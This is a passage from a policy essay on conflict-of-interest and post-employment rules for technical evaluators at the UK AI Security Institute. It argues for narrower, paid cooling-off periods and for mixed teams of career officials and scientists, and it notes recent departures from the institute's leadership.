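These rules suit long careers better than short technical appointments. If Britain applied the American one-year rule to a Chief Research Officer from Anthropic, that person could be barred from evaluating Anthropic's models for the whole expected term. Because there are so few leading developers, evaluating those models would be a large part of the job. In Brussels, the duty to report new jobs lasts twice as long as a technology specialist's first contract.

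The rules also focus on lobbying, which is not the main danger when an evaluator leaves. A former evaluator knows what the government's tests contain and could help a developer pass them without contacting an old colleague. They may also know the weak points of rival models. American law mostly restricts contact with officials rather than this kind of behind-the-scenes help.

Narrower rules would suit a short technical post better, and people should be paid to follow them. New arrivals should sell their shares in developers before they start, and someone else should sign off judgements on their former employer. Once an official begins job talks with a developer, they should lose access to its results and its rivals' secrets. The institute should also replace its private test questions when a senior evaluator leaves for a company. If it wants a Chief Research Officer to wait six months before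 joining a developer, it should pay them for those months. At £230,000 a year this would cost £115,000, a smaller loss than having a scientist turn down the post because of an unpaid ban.

### Career officials and mixed teams

Career officials avoid many of these problems. They rarely own shares in a developer, often have clearance already, and know how to get a minister to read a warning. Nate Burnikell, for example, worked on the government's Ukraine and COVID taskforces, was head of safety in the taskforce that became AISI, and later led AISI's research teams. Adam Beaumont had been in government since 2007, according to Transformer. Officials like these can learn a lot about evaluations over several years, but they still need a scientist to tell them when a method is wrong.

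Officials are dependent too, because the government decides their next promotion. A researcher on a one-year appointment risks less by contradicting a minister, but may be more careful about upsetting a future employer. A mixed team is therefore safer than either group alone, because someone on it will usually have little to lose by reporting a finding that is awkward for the government or for a company.

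As recently as June 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) listed leaders from GCHQ, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Oxford and technology investment. Since then Irving has left, Leung has stopped working there full-time, and the careers page has begun listing Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, as a former research director. If AISI can't recruit a Chief Research Officer from outside soon, it should promote one of its own senior researchers, who would already know the tests and the ministers and might stay longer than a year.
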